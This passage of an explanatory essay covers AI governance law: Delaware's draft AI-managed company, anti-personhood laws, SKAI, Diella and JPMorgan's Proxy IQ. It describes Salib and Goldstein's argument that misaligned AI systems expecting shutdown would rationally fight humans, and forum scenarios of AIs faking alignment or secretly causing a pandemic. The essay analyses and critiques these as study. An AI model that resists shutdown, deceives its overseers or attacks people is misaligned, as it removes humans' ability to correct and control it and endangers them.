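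The draft also has protections that an ordinary LLC lacks. One is the member's duty to keep adding capital, which creditors can enforce. Read literally, this duty could cancel the member's liability shield. If losing a large lawsuit left the company without adequate capital, the member would have to add money until it was adequately capitalized again. But another clause says that the member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. A court would have to decide which clause prevails. Neither side seems to have said much about this conflict in public, though it determines how far the shield protects the member.

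The owner also stays liable if it uses the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, and the draft counts a violation as wilful if the owner should have known the conduct was illegal. The owner owes the company a duty of care, but only the owner can sue in the company's name, so it is hard to see who would enforce that duty, except perhaps a receiver.

Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, thinks the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models. He also distrusts the built-in protections because much of the drafting predates public reports of AI agents breaching security. State senator Stephanie Hansen said those incidents gave her pause. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, replied that the incidents involved technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware's sandbox is a set of rules. He compared the technical kind to a firewall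 and Delaware's to a fire code, and said that nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall.

The distinction is fair, but the rules assume that the owner can shut the agent down. Applicants must swear that they can and describe their emergency measures, and no clause requires them to demonstrate a shutdown. In a background paper obtained by WHYY, Norm Ai executives list ways to restrain agents and acknowledge that the agents' behaviour may not be fully predictable in every situation.

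### Comer's letter and the contest for registrations

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Meyer about the plan. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* quotes his concern that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". Comer also suspected regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use state rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", and gave Delaware until 9 November.

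The suspicion has some basis. Patibanda-Sanchez refused to answer WHYY's questions about her relationship with Norm Ai. Delaware paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media. Callahan started an AI consulting business in 2025, and his business partner is also on the subcommittee. None of this shows that anyone wrote the draft to suit a client. Griffith says the subcommittee worked separately from the Secretary of State and had no role in choosing vendors.

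Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Meyer then questioned why a Kentucky congressman was writing to him five days before an election, and said Delaware would wait for the political winds to die down and "do what's right for the people of the state". He did not address liability.

Delaware's interest is partly financial. *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA ?* (RSE Magazine, 2026) reports that company registration fees bring the state nearly $2 billion a year, about a third of its budget, and describes Delaware as trying to stay ahead of Nevada and Texas. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this". The investor Mark Cuban has urged governors to let people incorporate with an AI agent, arguing that the first state to do so "makes a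 killing".

The trial itself would earn Delaware almost nothing. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so even a thousand of them would bring in $1 million, or 0.05% of the state's registration income. The larger gain would come later, if the AIC became the standard form and companies chose Delaware for it. Burns sees the shield as a way to bring in that money. He also warns that the registration business could disappear if the federal government took over corporate law, and Comer's letter makes that a little easier to imagine. Delaware therefore has a reason to compete for registrations by going first, but also to avoid provoking a federal takeover.

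The plan is not close to becoming law. Griffith said in late October that the wider AI commission had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the draft as of 19 November, and Spotlight Delaware expected its introduction in 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax or licence fee, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

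### States that deny AI personhood

Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. All three laws prevent government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) covers the courts, the legislature, local legislative bodies and any other state or local body that makes rules or judges cases. None of these may grant or recognise personhood for AI, land, bodies of water, plants, weather or astronomical objects.

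The Utah law would block an AI agent's claim to own a bank account. It would do little to stop a company from taking orders from an agent, because the company is already a legal person and the AI does not need to be recognised as one. The law also binds only public bodies and does not mention managers, so a Utah business could already give an agent Luna's job.

At least nine state legislatures have introduced or enacted laws of this sort, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The article calls these laws premature and too categorical because research on AI minds is still developing. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) listed it as still in committee that April. Tennessee's position is unclear because AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor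 signed a bill excluding AI from personhood, while The Regulatory Review listed Tennessee's bill as pending two months later.

Ohio's bill goes further than Utah's law. Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025 as the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*. He wants to rule out "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The bill would bar AI systems from marrying, from owning or controlling property, and from serving as a director, officer or manager of any company. Any such appointment would be void. Assets that an AI system generates or manages would go to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. Owners and users would be responsible for harm, and owners would have to maintain proper oversight.

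Ohio's House Bill 469 defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that the developers did not anticipate, but never uses the term again (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). This may not matter, because the owner or user would be responsible for any harm, anticipated or not. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025. TechNet, a technology industry group, testified against the bill.

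### A coffee trader under three sets of rules

Suppose a retired dentist puts $200,000 into a firm that buys unroasted coffee from importers and sells it to roasters. An AI agent finds the beans, sets the prices, signs the contracts and pays the bills. The dentist checks the bank balance every few months. In its first year the firm makes $40,000, which she leaves in the account. In the second year, the agent sells a shipment of mouldy beans, although it had a laboratory report about the mould in its inbox. The roasters sue and win $600,000.

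Under present law, she would probably use an ordinary LLC with herself as manager on paper. She owns the LLC, which owns the beans and the money. The roasters can take the firm's $240,000 but are left $360,000 short, unless a court finds that she was personally at fault or had abused the company form. They might also have to argue about whether the company "knew" of a report that no human had opened. In practice the agent runs the firm, but she can change its instructions or cut off its bank access whenever she wants.

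Under the Delaware draft, the dentist can't join the trial as an individual, so she sets up an LLC, which becomes the member of her AIC. The AIC owns the beans and the money. The agent, which was already the manager in practice, is now the legal manager too. The roasters no longer have to argue about the laboratory report, because the draft presumes that the company knew what was in the agent's inbox.

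If the minimum capital is $100,000, the AIC needs more than $700,000 in assets to be adequately capitalized after the judgment, and it has $240,000. If the duty to add capital overrides the shield, her LLC owes the AIC a little over $460,000, and the roasters get paid in full. Otherwise, they are $360,000 short, as before.

But the duty falls on her LLC, which may own nothing except the AIC. The rule that keeps individuals out of the trial gives her a second layer of protection from liability. The committee asks for proof that the applicant itself has enough capital, so a careful committee could spot an empty LLC before admitting it. However, an LLC that had enough capital when it was admitted might be empty by the second year.

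Her effective control is much the same as before. She can rebuild or replace the agent, and after the first year she could have withdrawn the $40,000 profit. She also has a full record of what the agent did, which she can read if she chooses.

Under the Ohio bill, the agent cannot be the manager, so the dentist keeps her name on the paperwork. The firm's assets go to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the AI. That could be her LLC, the dentist herself, or the company that built the model, and the bill does not rank them. A court would surely not give the assets to the model's developer, but the wording is open to dispute.

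The bill changes liability more, making the owner or user of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes. It defines "owner" to include anyone who exercises authority over the system, and it restricts the use of ordinary corporate protections to escape responsibility for direct harm by AI. The roasters could use both provisions to pursue the dentist for the missing $360,000. They could also argue that she was negligent because she never checked on the agent.

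Her lawyer would point to another clause, which protects the "key stakeholders" of an AI system from claims under the bill unless the other side proves some abuse of the company form. One such abuse is exercising direct control over the AI while hiding behind layers of companies. A dentist who never looks at the firm hasn't exercised direct control, so the bill may protect her for the same lack of supervision it penalizes.

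The ban on AI managers hardly affects who decides what the firm buys, since the dentist can still sign whatever the agent proposes. The duty of oversight has a better chance of changing her behaviour, because failing to supervise the agent could cost her money. Neither Utah's law nor the Delaware draft contains a comparable duty owed to the people an agent might harm.

The two approaches could also conflict. Suppose both became law, and her Delaware AIC sold coffee to a roaster in Cleveland. Under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware law would normally decide who manages the company, in this case the agent. But the Ohio bill voids the appointment of an AI manager in "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", with no exception for companies from other states. If the price of coffee fell after the sale, the roaster would have a good reason to argue that the agent's appointment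 was void.

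## A proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights

The dentist in the coffee example can cut off her agent's bank access at any time, and the bills in Delaware and Ohio assume that owners like her will keep that power. People mostly obey ownership law because they do better under it than by fighting the police. An AI system that could fight and expected its owner to delete it might do better by fighting.

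In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that current law pushes capable systems towards that choice. They would give such systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can. They set aside whether an AI system can feel anything, because their aim is to protect humans and only the system's behaviour matters for that.

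The argument covers only misaligned systems, meaning those that pursue goals people do not want. They must also plan around what others are likely to do and have moderate power. Salib and Goldstein call a system low-power if people can reliably control it, such as GPT-4, which its owner could switch off immediately. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Moderate power is the wide range in between, around human ability.

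### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein treat all people as one player and all AI systems as another. Each can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Both sides attack to win for good, because a half-beaten opponent could strike back. The manuscript version of the article gives these payoffs, with the AI's number first:

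| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AI expects people to attack, attacking gives it a payoff of 1,000 and ignoring them gives it nothing. If it expects people to leave it alone, attacking gives it 5,000 and ignoring them gives it 3,000. The AI does better by attacking in both cases. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

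The numbers are invented, and for this result only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein justify the order by the incentives that ownership gives an AI company. The company owns all of the system's time and earnings, so it loses whatever effort the system spends on its own goals. If a system shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company will want to shut the system down and replace it, and the courts and police will back the company. The system then has a reason to resist the company and everyone likely to help it. The company benefits from the shutdown, but the whole population shares the risk of retaliation.

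The model's result depends heavily on the payoff of 5,000 for a surprise attack. If such an attack were worth only 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and each would only need to trust the other to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is the best-known model of such conflicts and the hardest to escape. The model therefore explains well how a war could be rational for both sides, but it is weak evidence that one is coming.

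### Contracts as a way out

They argue that threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing left to lose. They also doubt that a right not to be shut down or reprogrammed would be enough on its own, because the owner could still make the system work non-stop for human goals. In their example, this right raises the AI's payoff for obeying from 0 to 1,500 and cuts people's payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000.

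This peace is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000, so the peace holds only if a surprise attack was originally worth more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that it fails at 3,999. It also depends on people continuing to exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, the AI could gain 5,000 by attacking them. The AI also has reason to doubt that people will keep honouring a right that costs them money.

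Contracts are different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. Without a court, each side would be tempted to take what it was promised and give nothing back, so neither would make the trade. In the manuscript's example, a buyer values some goods at 6 and pays the seller 3, which leaves each of them with 3. Without a deal, each has 1. A court removes the temptation to cheat by making the cheat pay compensation.

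A contract not to start a war would be worthless, since the loser would have no court in which to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on small, ordinary trades to deter an attack. Each trade gives each side a payoff of only 3, but trades can repeat and an attack happens once. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have got from a surprise attack.

They leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only up to a point. Suppose that after each trade there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that trading ends for good, perhaps because a new government cancels the rights. The players can then expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in all, and the surprise attack is the better choice. At these payoffs, peace is better only if the risk is below 6 in 10,000 per trade. Larger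 trades would make peace the better choice even at somewhat higher risks, so the result depends heavily on how much people and AI systems could gain from each other.

The model also stops predicting peace if both sides know which trade will be the last. Each would attack then, since it would have no future trade to lose. Expecting this, each would attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the first trade. Salib and Goldstein note that peace requires a game with no fixed end.

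Even then, peace is only one of two stable outcomes. If the AI expects people to attack, its best reply is still to attack. Partly for this reason, the proposal is to grant the rights early, as soon as AI systems can use them to their own benefit. People would be giving something up by sharing the gains with a system they could simply dominate, so sharing would be a believable sign that they meant to cooperate.

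The evidence offered for the proposal comes from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are decent evidence that trade makes people more peaceful, but much weaker evidence that it would do the same for a trading partner that keeps getting more capable and may stop needing the other side.

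### What people could sell

The AI will keep trading with people only if they have something it wants. It might buy resources from them until it has all it can use, but after that, people have to sell it their work for the trade to continue.

Salib and Goldstein expect that AI will eventually be more efficient than people at every task it values. They think it might still hire people because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up by doing a task. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need a full hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost work, so she hires the accountant.

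An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to look after its servers, so that it could spend its computing power on primes. But this works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could pay them well. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do the work itself, seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would get round the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors. Even so, the energy limit could harm people, because a shortage that slows AI down would also give it a reason to stop sharing energy with them.

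An AI might also use the wealth it earned through these rights to go from moderate to high power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could lose money, or its licence to do certain kinds of business, if it improved itself without human oversight, bought weapons or political influence, or failed to log how it used its computers. These penalties are possible only once the AI has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves or copy themselves freely, and any general right to privacy.

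The proposal would move some control away from people even if it worked perfectly. An AI with its own money could start and fund projects without asking anyone. Its maker could no longer shut it down at will, and the owner's veto would be limited to what a court would enforce. People would give up this control to prevent a violent loss of all of it.

### Whether AI systems would leave people out

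Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superintelligence would kill everyone, reject the hope that AI systems will need property law and therefore respect our property. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a single AI might dominate all the others, or that several might merge or build a joint successor. Even if many remained, they could respect each other's property and ignore ours, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking his hens' eggs. AI systems might also be able to make deals by inspecting each other's minds to check who is honest, and people are not equipped to join such deals.

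They ask the reader to imagine a city where the law gives mice most of the property and lets them make the big decisions by running over a board. They predict that the human residents would eventually take over, leaving the mice with little or no real power, but they cannot say when.

Part of this reply does not apply to Salib and Goldstein's argument, which already treats all AI systems as a single player. In their argument, peace depends on how damaging a war would be and on what people can sell, not on AI systems needing rules among themselves. The mice are also a poor stand-in for people in the next few years, because people, unlike mice, can be told how to do a job and could sabotage a power station.

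The city is a much better analogy for people facing a high-power system, but the two sides agree about that case. Salib and Goldstein write of rights for such a system, "We are dead either way." The two sides disagree about how long AI will stay at moderate power and whether anything people do during that stage will carry over. A few months may be too short for 1,667 trades, but over decades, courts and duties could become habits for both people and AI systems.

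### The case for letting AI systems go free

*Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also starts from the period before AI can overpower people. It predicts that misaligned agents will appear by then and look for a way out, either by escaping onto other computers or by asking for legal rights. If people responded only with tighter control, it argues, the systems would have every reason to pretend to be aligned while getting better at deception. An AI that could own things and trade openly could buy what it wanted, such as paperclips, and would have less to hide. The post would keep some controls, and argues that little would be lost if alignment turns out to be easy, because aligned systems could give their income away.

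A commenter compared the proposal to handing burglars our money so that they no longer have to sneak around. He argued that wherever the law draws the line, some systems will gain by secretly crossing it. An AI that can make more paperclips with property than without might make even more if it also caused a pandemic, since it would not get ill. The author replied that most agents would do better by cooperating, and cited the political scientist James Fearon, who explained wars between rational states as failures of bargaining. The commenter answered that a bargain to prevent a pandemic would be extortion, and that an AI able to profit from a secret attack may not be able to threaten one in public.

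He imagined an AI that could double its wealth by releasing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. If it loses everything when caught, it still ends up with 1.2 times its original wealth on average, so the crime is profitable. Above a 50% chance of getting caught, it loses wealth on average. The game has a serious gap because it includes open war and honest trade but not secret crime. Requiring AIs to keep logs and accept monitoring could fill that gap, so the proposal needs the kind of control it was supposed to make less necessary.

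In the LessWrong discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. One co-author replied that this depends on what people can still do better or more cheaply than AI. The co-author also pointed to cost disease, the tendency for slow, labour-intensive work to take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. That could keep human incomes up, but only in work that machines cannot also make cheaper.

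*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, another forum post, distinguishes peaceful from violent human disempowerment and treats AI systems as possible moral agents who might be trusted to shape the future. On that view, succession by purchase would still be succession, but it could be a good result.

### Owning things without working

Even if AI systems never get these rights and people keep everything they own, that property might not be safe once people's work earned little. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives, as a guess, a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below what a person needs to live on within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. People could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity, it adds, though all three depend on somebody continuing to pay.

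The best reason to expect people to keep what they own is that ownership has never depended on the owner being useful. A pensioner who hasn't worked for 20 years still gets her dividends. Owners might even gain power. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that it is hard to buy talent with money today because brilliant people are scarce and hard to identify, whereas anyone who can pay could run more copies of a brilliant AI. This assumes that the copies do what their owners tell them.

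Growth could help too. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, which argues for AI property rights on economic grounds, suggests that people in 2100 might look back on those of 2025 as people in 1975 looked back on those of 1800. In an economy that rich, even a small stake would buy a comfortable life, as long as the law still recognized it.

Governments have had practical reasons to protect owners. They needed people to work, fight and pay taxes, and even the richest person could not live without the rest of society. If machines did all of that, a government or an AI system that seized people's savings would lose much less. This argument assumes that people's usefulness, rather than law or habit, has mostly protected their property. The history of conquest gives this some support since, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, people did not respect the property of other human cultures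 until fairly recently. In Salib and Goldstein's model, too, seizing everything is again the AI's best move once human work is worthless to it.

The pensioner's example is weaker evidence than it seems, because she can vote and lives among workers who hope to retire themselves. Her dividends show that people who have stopped working can keep their property while others still work, but nobody has seen a society where almost everyone has stopped working.

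Whether human property stays safe probably depends on who commands the machines that enforce the law. If people do, the safety of property remains a political question between people. If AI systems decide for themselves, people keep their property only as long as taking it isn't worth the trouble. If people held 1% of a vast economy, an AI with modest wants might leave them alone, but one looking for prime numbers would always have a use for their share.

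### An AI with no owner

Ownership can also fail because nobody knows who the owner is. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Frank Fagan (2026) imagines a newsletter that software compiles from the web, emails to subscribers and charges for automatically. If the record of its owner disappeared, the software would keep publishing and collecting money. Unlike Bayern's company without members, the software would have no legal shell.

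Fagan, a law professor in Houston, worries mainly about tax. If nobody can trace the income of an ownerless tax-filing service, it can undercut competitors that pay tax, and people would then have a reason to hide who owns their software. The economist Tyler Cowen has raised a similar problem with agents that create other agents unprompted, and thinks nobody owns the offspring. Fagan disagrees and thinks old property rules can supply an owner:

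- If someone can trace the AI to its creator, the creator owns it under the law of accession, by which the owner of a cow also owns her calf.
- If the trail is lost but the AI runs on a server that only one person or company uses, it belongs to them by the same rule.
- If it runs on a large hosting service such as Microsoft's, it goes to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody, much as an abandoned object goes to its finder.

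Where taking an AI would cost more than it is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Joel Leibo and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI that keeps paying its own server costs after its owner dies, and compares it to a ship. Under maritime law, someone with a claim against a ship can ask a court to arrest the vessel, even if the owner is out of reach, and the court can then sell it to pay the claim. A court could treat the AI's account and software the same way, so that customers the AI had cheated could be paid without anyone first finding an heir.

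A ship is easier to arrest than an AI because it can be in only one port at a time. An AI might have copies on several hosting services and keep its money in a digital wallet that no bank can freeze. In practice, the court would need the hosting company or the payment processor to cooperate. That should be enough for a newsletter, but it may not be for a system that plans ahead, which could move its money and copies as soon as it learned of the claim.

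For such a system, Fagan's solution also conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's. Fagan's bounty for breaking into an ownerless AI and taking it over is, in their terms, a reward for attacking first, and an AI that knew about the bounty would have good reason to hide or fight. Under Salib and Goldstein's plan, the AI would own its earnings and could be taxed on them, and anyone who broke in to take it over would be a thief.

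## An AI on a wealth fund's board and an AI procurement minister

AI systems have no right to own property, but two governments have announced AI office-holders. In September 2025, Kazakhstan put a system called SKAI on the board of its sovereign wealth fund. The same month, Albania appointed a system called Diella as a minister to clean up public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services from private firms. The test of whether either system has effective control is whether it has changed a decision.

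### SKAI's seat on the board

The fund, Samruk-Kazyna, holds state stakes in companies that produce oil, uranium and electricity. The government is its only shareholder and chooses the directors. The prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs the board. SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced it as an "independent" member with voting rights, and the fund's chief executive called this a "quantum leap" in which technology and people would make decisions together. The regional news agency Fergana wondered whether it was a publicity stunt.

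An independent director is supposed to have no ties to the owner or the managers that could sway their judgement. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model that belongs to the country's AI ministry, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына* (2026), and on a supercomputer that belongs to one of the fund's own companies. The government therefore owns both the fund and the model that is meant to judge the fund independently. The fund seems to have stopped calling SKAI independent. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page lists four independent directors, all human, and SKAI as an ordinary member.

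People decide what comes before the board. The board follows an annual plan, and some of the projects it oversees come from presidential directives. Committees of directors study the papers first. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* shows that at the end of 2025 SKAI was on neither the audit committee nor the nominations and pay committee. SKAI then analyses each item using the fund's records, including board decisions since 2008, produces an opinion and votes on that basis. The board decides by simple majority, so SKAI cannot decide an item alone.

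The AI's vote would rarely change the board's decision. For most of SKAI's first three months, the board had six human directors, so SKAI could only have broken a three-three tie. Since then there have usually been seven, and SKAI can change the result only if they split four to three in favour and it votes no, producing a tie. No such split seems to have happened in 2025. The fund's managing director for digitalisation told a government briefing in January 2026 that SKAI and the other directors had voted "for" on practically every item, BAQ.KZ reported.

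SKAI's opinions could still matter more than its vote. If SKAI pointed out that the board had approved a similar pipeline in 2012 and lost money on it, a director might change her mind. But an adviser can do that without a seat. IHC, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, made its AI system, Aiden Insight, a board observer that follows discussions and offers analysis. The wealth fund says it uses AI in board work to process information and prepare recommendations.

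### Who can object to an AI director

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a "natural person", meaning a human, to be a director. When QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, complained, the fund pointed to a separate law under which its sole shareholder elects the board. The lawyer Yersain Ospanov (2025) argues in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that this law covers who elects the directors, not who is eligible. The financial regulator took the same view in January 2026, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. It told QAMS that the rule binds every joint-stock company, including state-owned ones, and that an independent director must be a person who can exercise professional judgement and bear personal liability.

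Kazakh law also forbids directors to delegate their work. Ospanov asked who would sign for SKAI when the board votes by post or email instead of meeting, since people have to upload its documents and might have to sign its ballots. By the fund's own figures, SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election. The board met in person only five times in 2025, so SKAI must have cast at least one of its six votes by absentee ballot, and someone must have submitted that ballot or set up the system that did.

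SKAI has kept its seat anyway. The fund's *Board of Directors* list still included it in late August 2026, seven months after the regulator's reply. In May, the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) reported that the board consisted of "eight people", a total that is correct only if it counts SKAI.

The law is hard to enforce because few people can go to court over it. Directors can challenge decisions they voted against or missed, and shareholders can challenge decisions that harm them or the company. But the only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI, and the human directors have so far voted with the majority. Minority investors in the fund's subsidiaries do not own shares in the fund. Ospanov advises people who do business with the fund to get a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision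 because SKAI took part in it. Nobody can sue SKAI because it has no legal personality, so the humans on the board answer for its decisions.

Aq Zhaiyq's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева* reports that President Tokayev has ordered a reform and performance review of the fund by 31 March 2027. The order calls for more use of AI, so it is unlikely to harm SKAI.

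The fund's other AI agents may matter more than the one on its board. More than 35 already work in areas such as finance, procurement, legal support and investment. The fund wants to extend them to its companies and, within two years, to have "AI support" for up to 70% of decisions, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*. "Support" could mean anything from a summary to a finished recommendation that nobody questions. An agent that writes an investment paper can affect which options the directors see, and agents can influence hundreds of other decisions in the same way without those decisions ever reaching the board.

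### Diella and the tenders

Diella started as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The state's information agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his cabinet and make tenders for public contracts "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025).

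Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that Rama made his case for this to the New York Times in January, saying that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and does not fear reprisals, and that fair dealings are hard in "a country of cousins". An official choosing between his cousin's building firm and a stranger's has a conflict of interest that software does not have.

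Under the plan, a ministry would still decide to build a road and find the money for it. Construction firms would submit bids, and Diella would assess each one. Rama said that responsibility for awarding contracts would move from the ministries to the AI platform "step-by-step", Firstpost reported. That would give Diella real control over public money, because it would choose which firm gets the contract. At the time, the government had not disclosed how much human oversight there would be. Diella would be an adviser if an official could reject its choice and pick another bidder, but it would be making the decision if the official had to sign whatever it chose.

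Legal responsibility for Diella is clearer, because the third article of the president's decree on the new government makes Rama directly responsible for it, according to the Tirana Times (2025). The opposition appealed to the Constitutional Court over who would be accountable for the AI's decisions, and its leader, Sali Berisha, asked parliament, "Who will control Diella?" The decree suggests that Rama will. If the plan works as announced, the power to award contracts will move from ministers to a system under the prime minister. That would be a large shift of power within the government from several people to one, even if Diella only followed rules written by Rama's staff.

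The AI researcher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, quoted in Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*, worries that if people believe the machine is perfect, they will feel unable to go against its decisions. Rama could presumably overrule Diella, but he might not use this veto because it would be embarrassing to explain why he had rejected the choice of a system he had called incorruptible.

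### Diella's first year

Much of the news about Diella since then has come from a lawsuit and a scandal. Diella has the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha, who says that she agreed to this only for the e-Albania assistant. Her contract expired at the end of 2025, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*. She is suing for €1 million. The defendants are the Council of Ministers, the prime minister, AKSHI and a private company that worked on the project, but not Diella itself. In early 2026 a Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to continue. The government has called the suit absurd.

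The scandal concerns an alleged scheme to rig tenders at AKSHI, which investigators are looking into, the Spanish news agency EFE reported in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. These allegations do not show that anyone used Diella to rig a tender, but they do expose a gap in Rama's argument. Diella cannot take a bribe, but someone has to write its instructions, choose the documents it sees and decide how much weight price gets against experience. Those people can take bribes and may have relatives to favour. Bribing one of them could be worth more than bribing a single ministry official, because the same settings could apply to every tender.

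The claims for Diella have also become more modest. At the United Nations on 25 September 2026, Rama said that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper on Albanian procurement, describes Diella's role in tenders as something the prime minister had said it would do. Neither is evidence that Diella has awarded a contract. Better evidence would be a published award that included Diella's scores for each bid, the name of the official who approved the award and whether that official could have refused.

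### An asset manager's votes

JPMorgan Asset Management, part of the American bank JPMorgan Chase, uses an AI system that has no board seat or title. The company manages more than $7 trillion for its clients and votes on their behalf at thousands of shareholder meetings a year. Shareholders vote on board members, the chief executive's pay and proposals from other shareholders. Few investors have time to study all of this, so many buy research and voting recommendations from firms called proxy advisers. The two biggest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

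In January 2026 JPMorgan stopped using both advisers for its votes at American companies and replaced them with Proxy IQ, an AI platform it had built itself. Fortune (2026) called this the first such move by a major asset manager. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had complained of the advisers' "undue influence", and President Trump had just ordered federal agencies to investigate them. Banking Dive reported that JPMorgan planned to finish the change in the first quarter, in time for the spring season when most American companies hold their annual meetings.

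A company's board or one of its shareholders puts items on the ballot, not Proxy IQ. According to an internal memo described by Private Banker International, Proxy IQ collects and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produces recommendations for JPMorgan's portfolio managers, who decide which shares to hold. The managers don't have to follow the recommendations. JPMorgan casts the vote and is accountable to its clients for it.

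In principle, the managers could check every vote. If each of the 3,000 meetings has ten items and a manager spends five minutes on each of the 30,000 votes, the work takes 2,500 hours, or 50 hours each for 50 managers. A company with $7 trillion can afford this. But most of the votes are routine, such as re-electing directors nobody objects to, so the managers' attention could fade in the way Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe. The best measure of Proxy IQ's influence would be how often managers vote against its recommendations, compared with how often they used to vote against those of ISS or Glass Lewis.

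Some of that influence never belonged to the managers. If they mostly followed the proxy advisers before, the main change is that JPMorgan's software now does what analysts at two outside firms used to do. JPMorgan also gains influence because its own staff can now decide what Proxy IQ looks for, just as at least part of Diella's power goes to the people who set it up.

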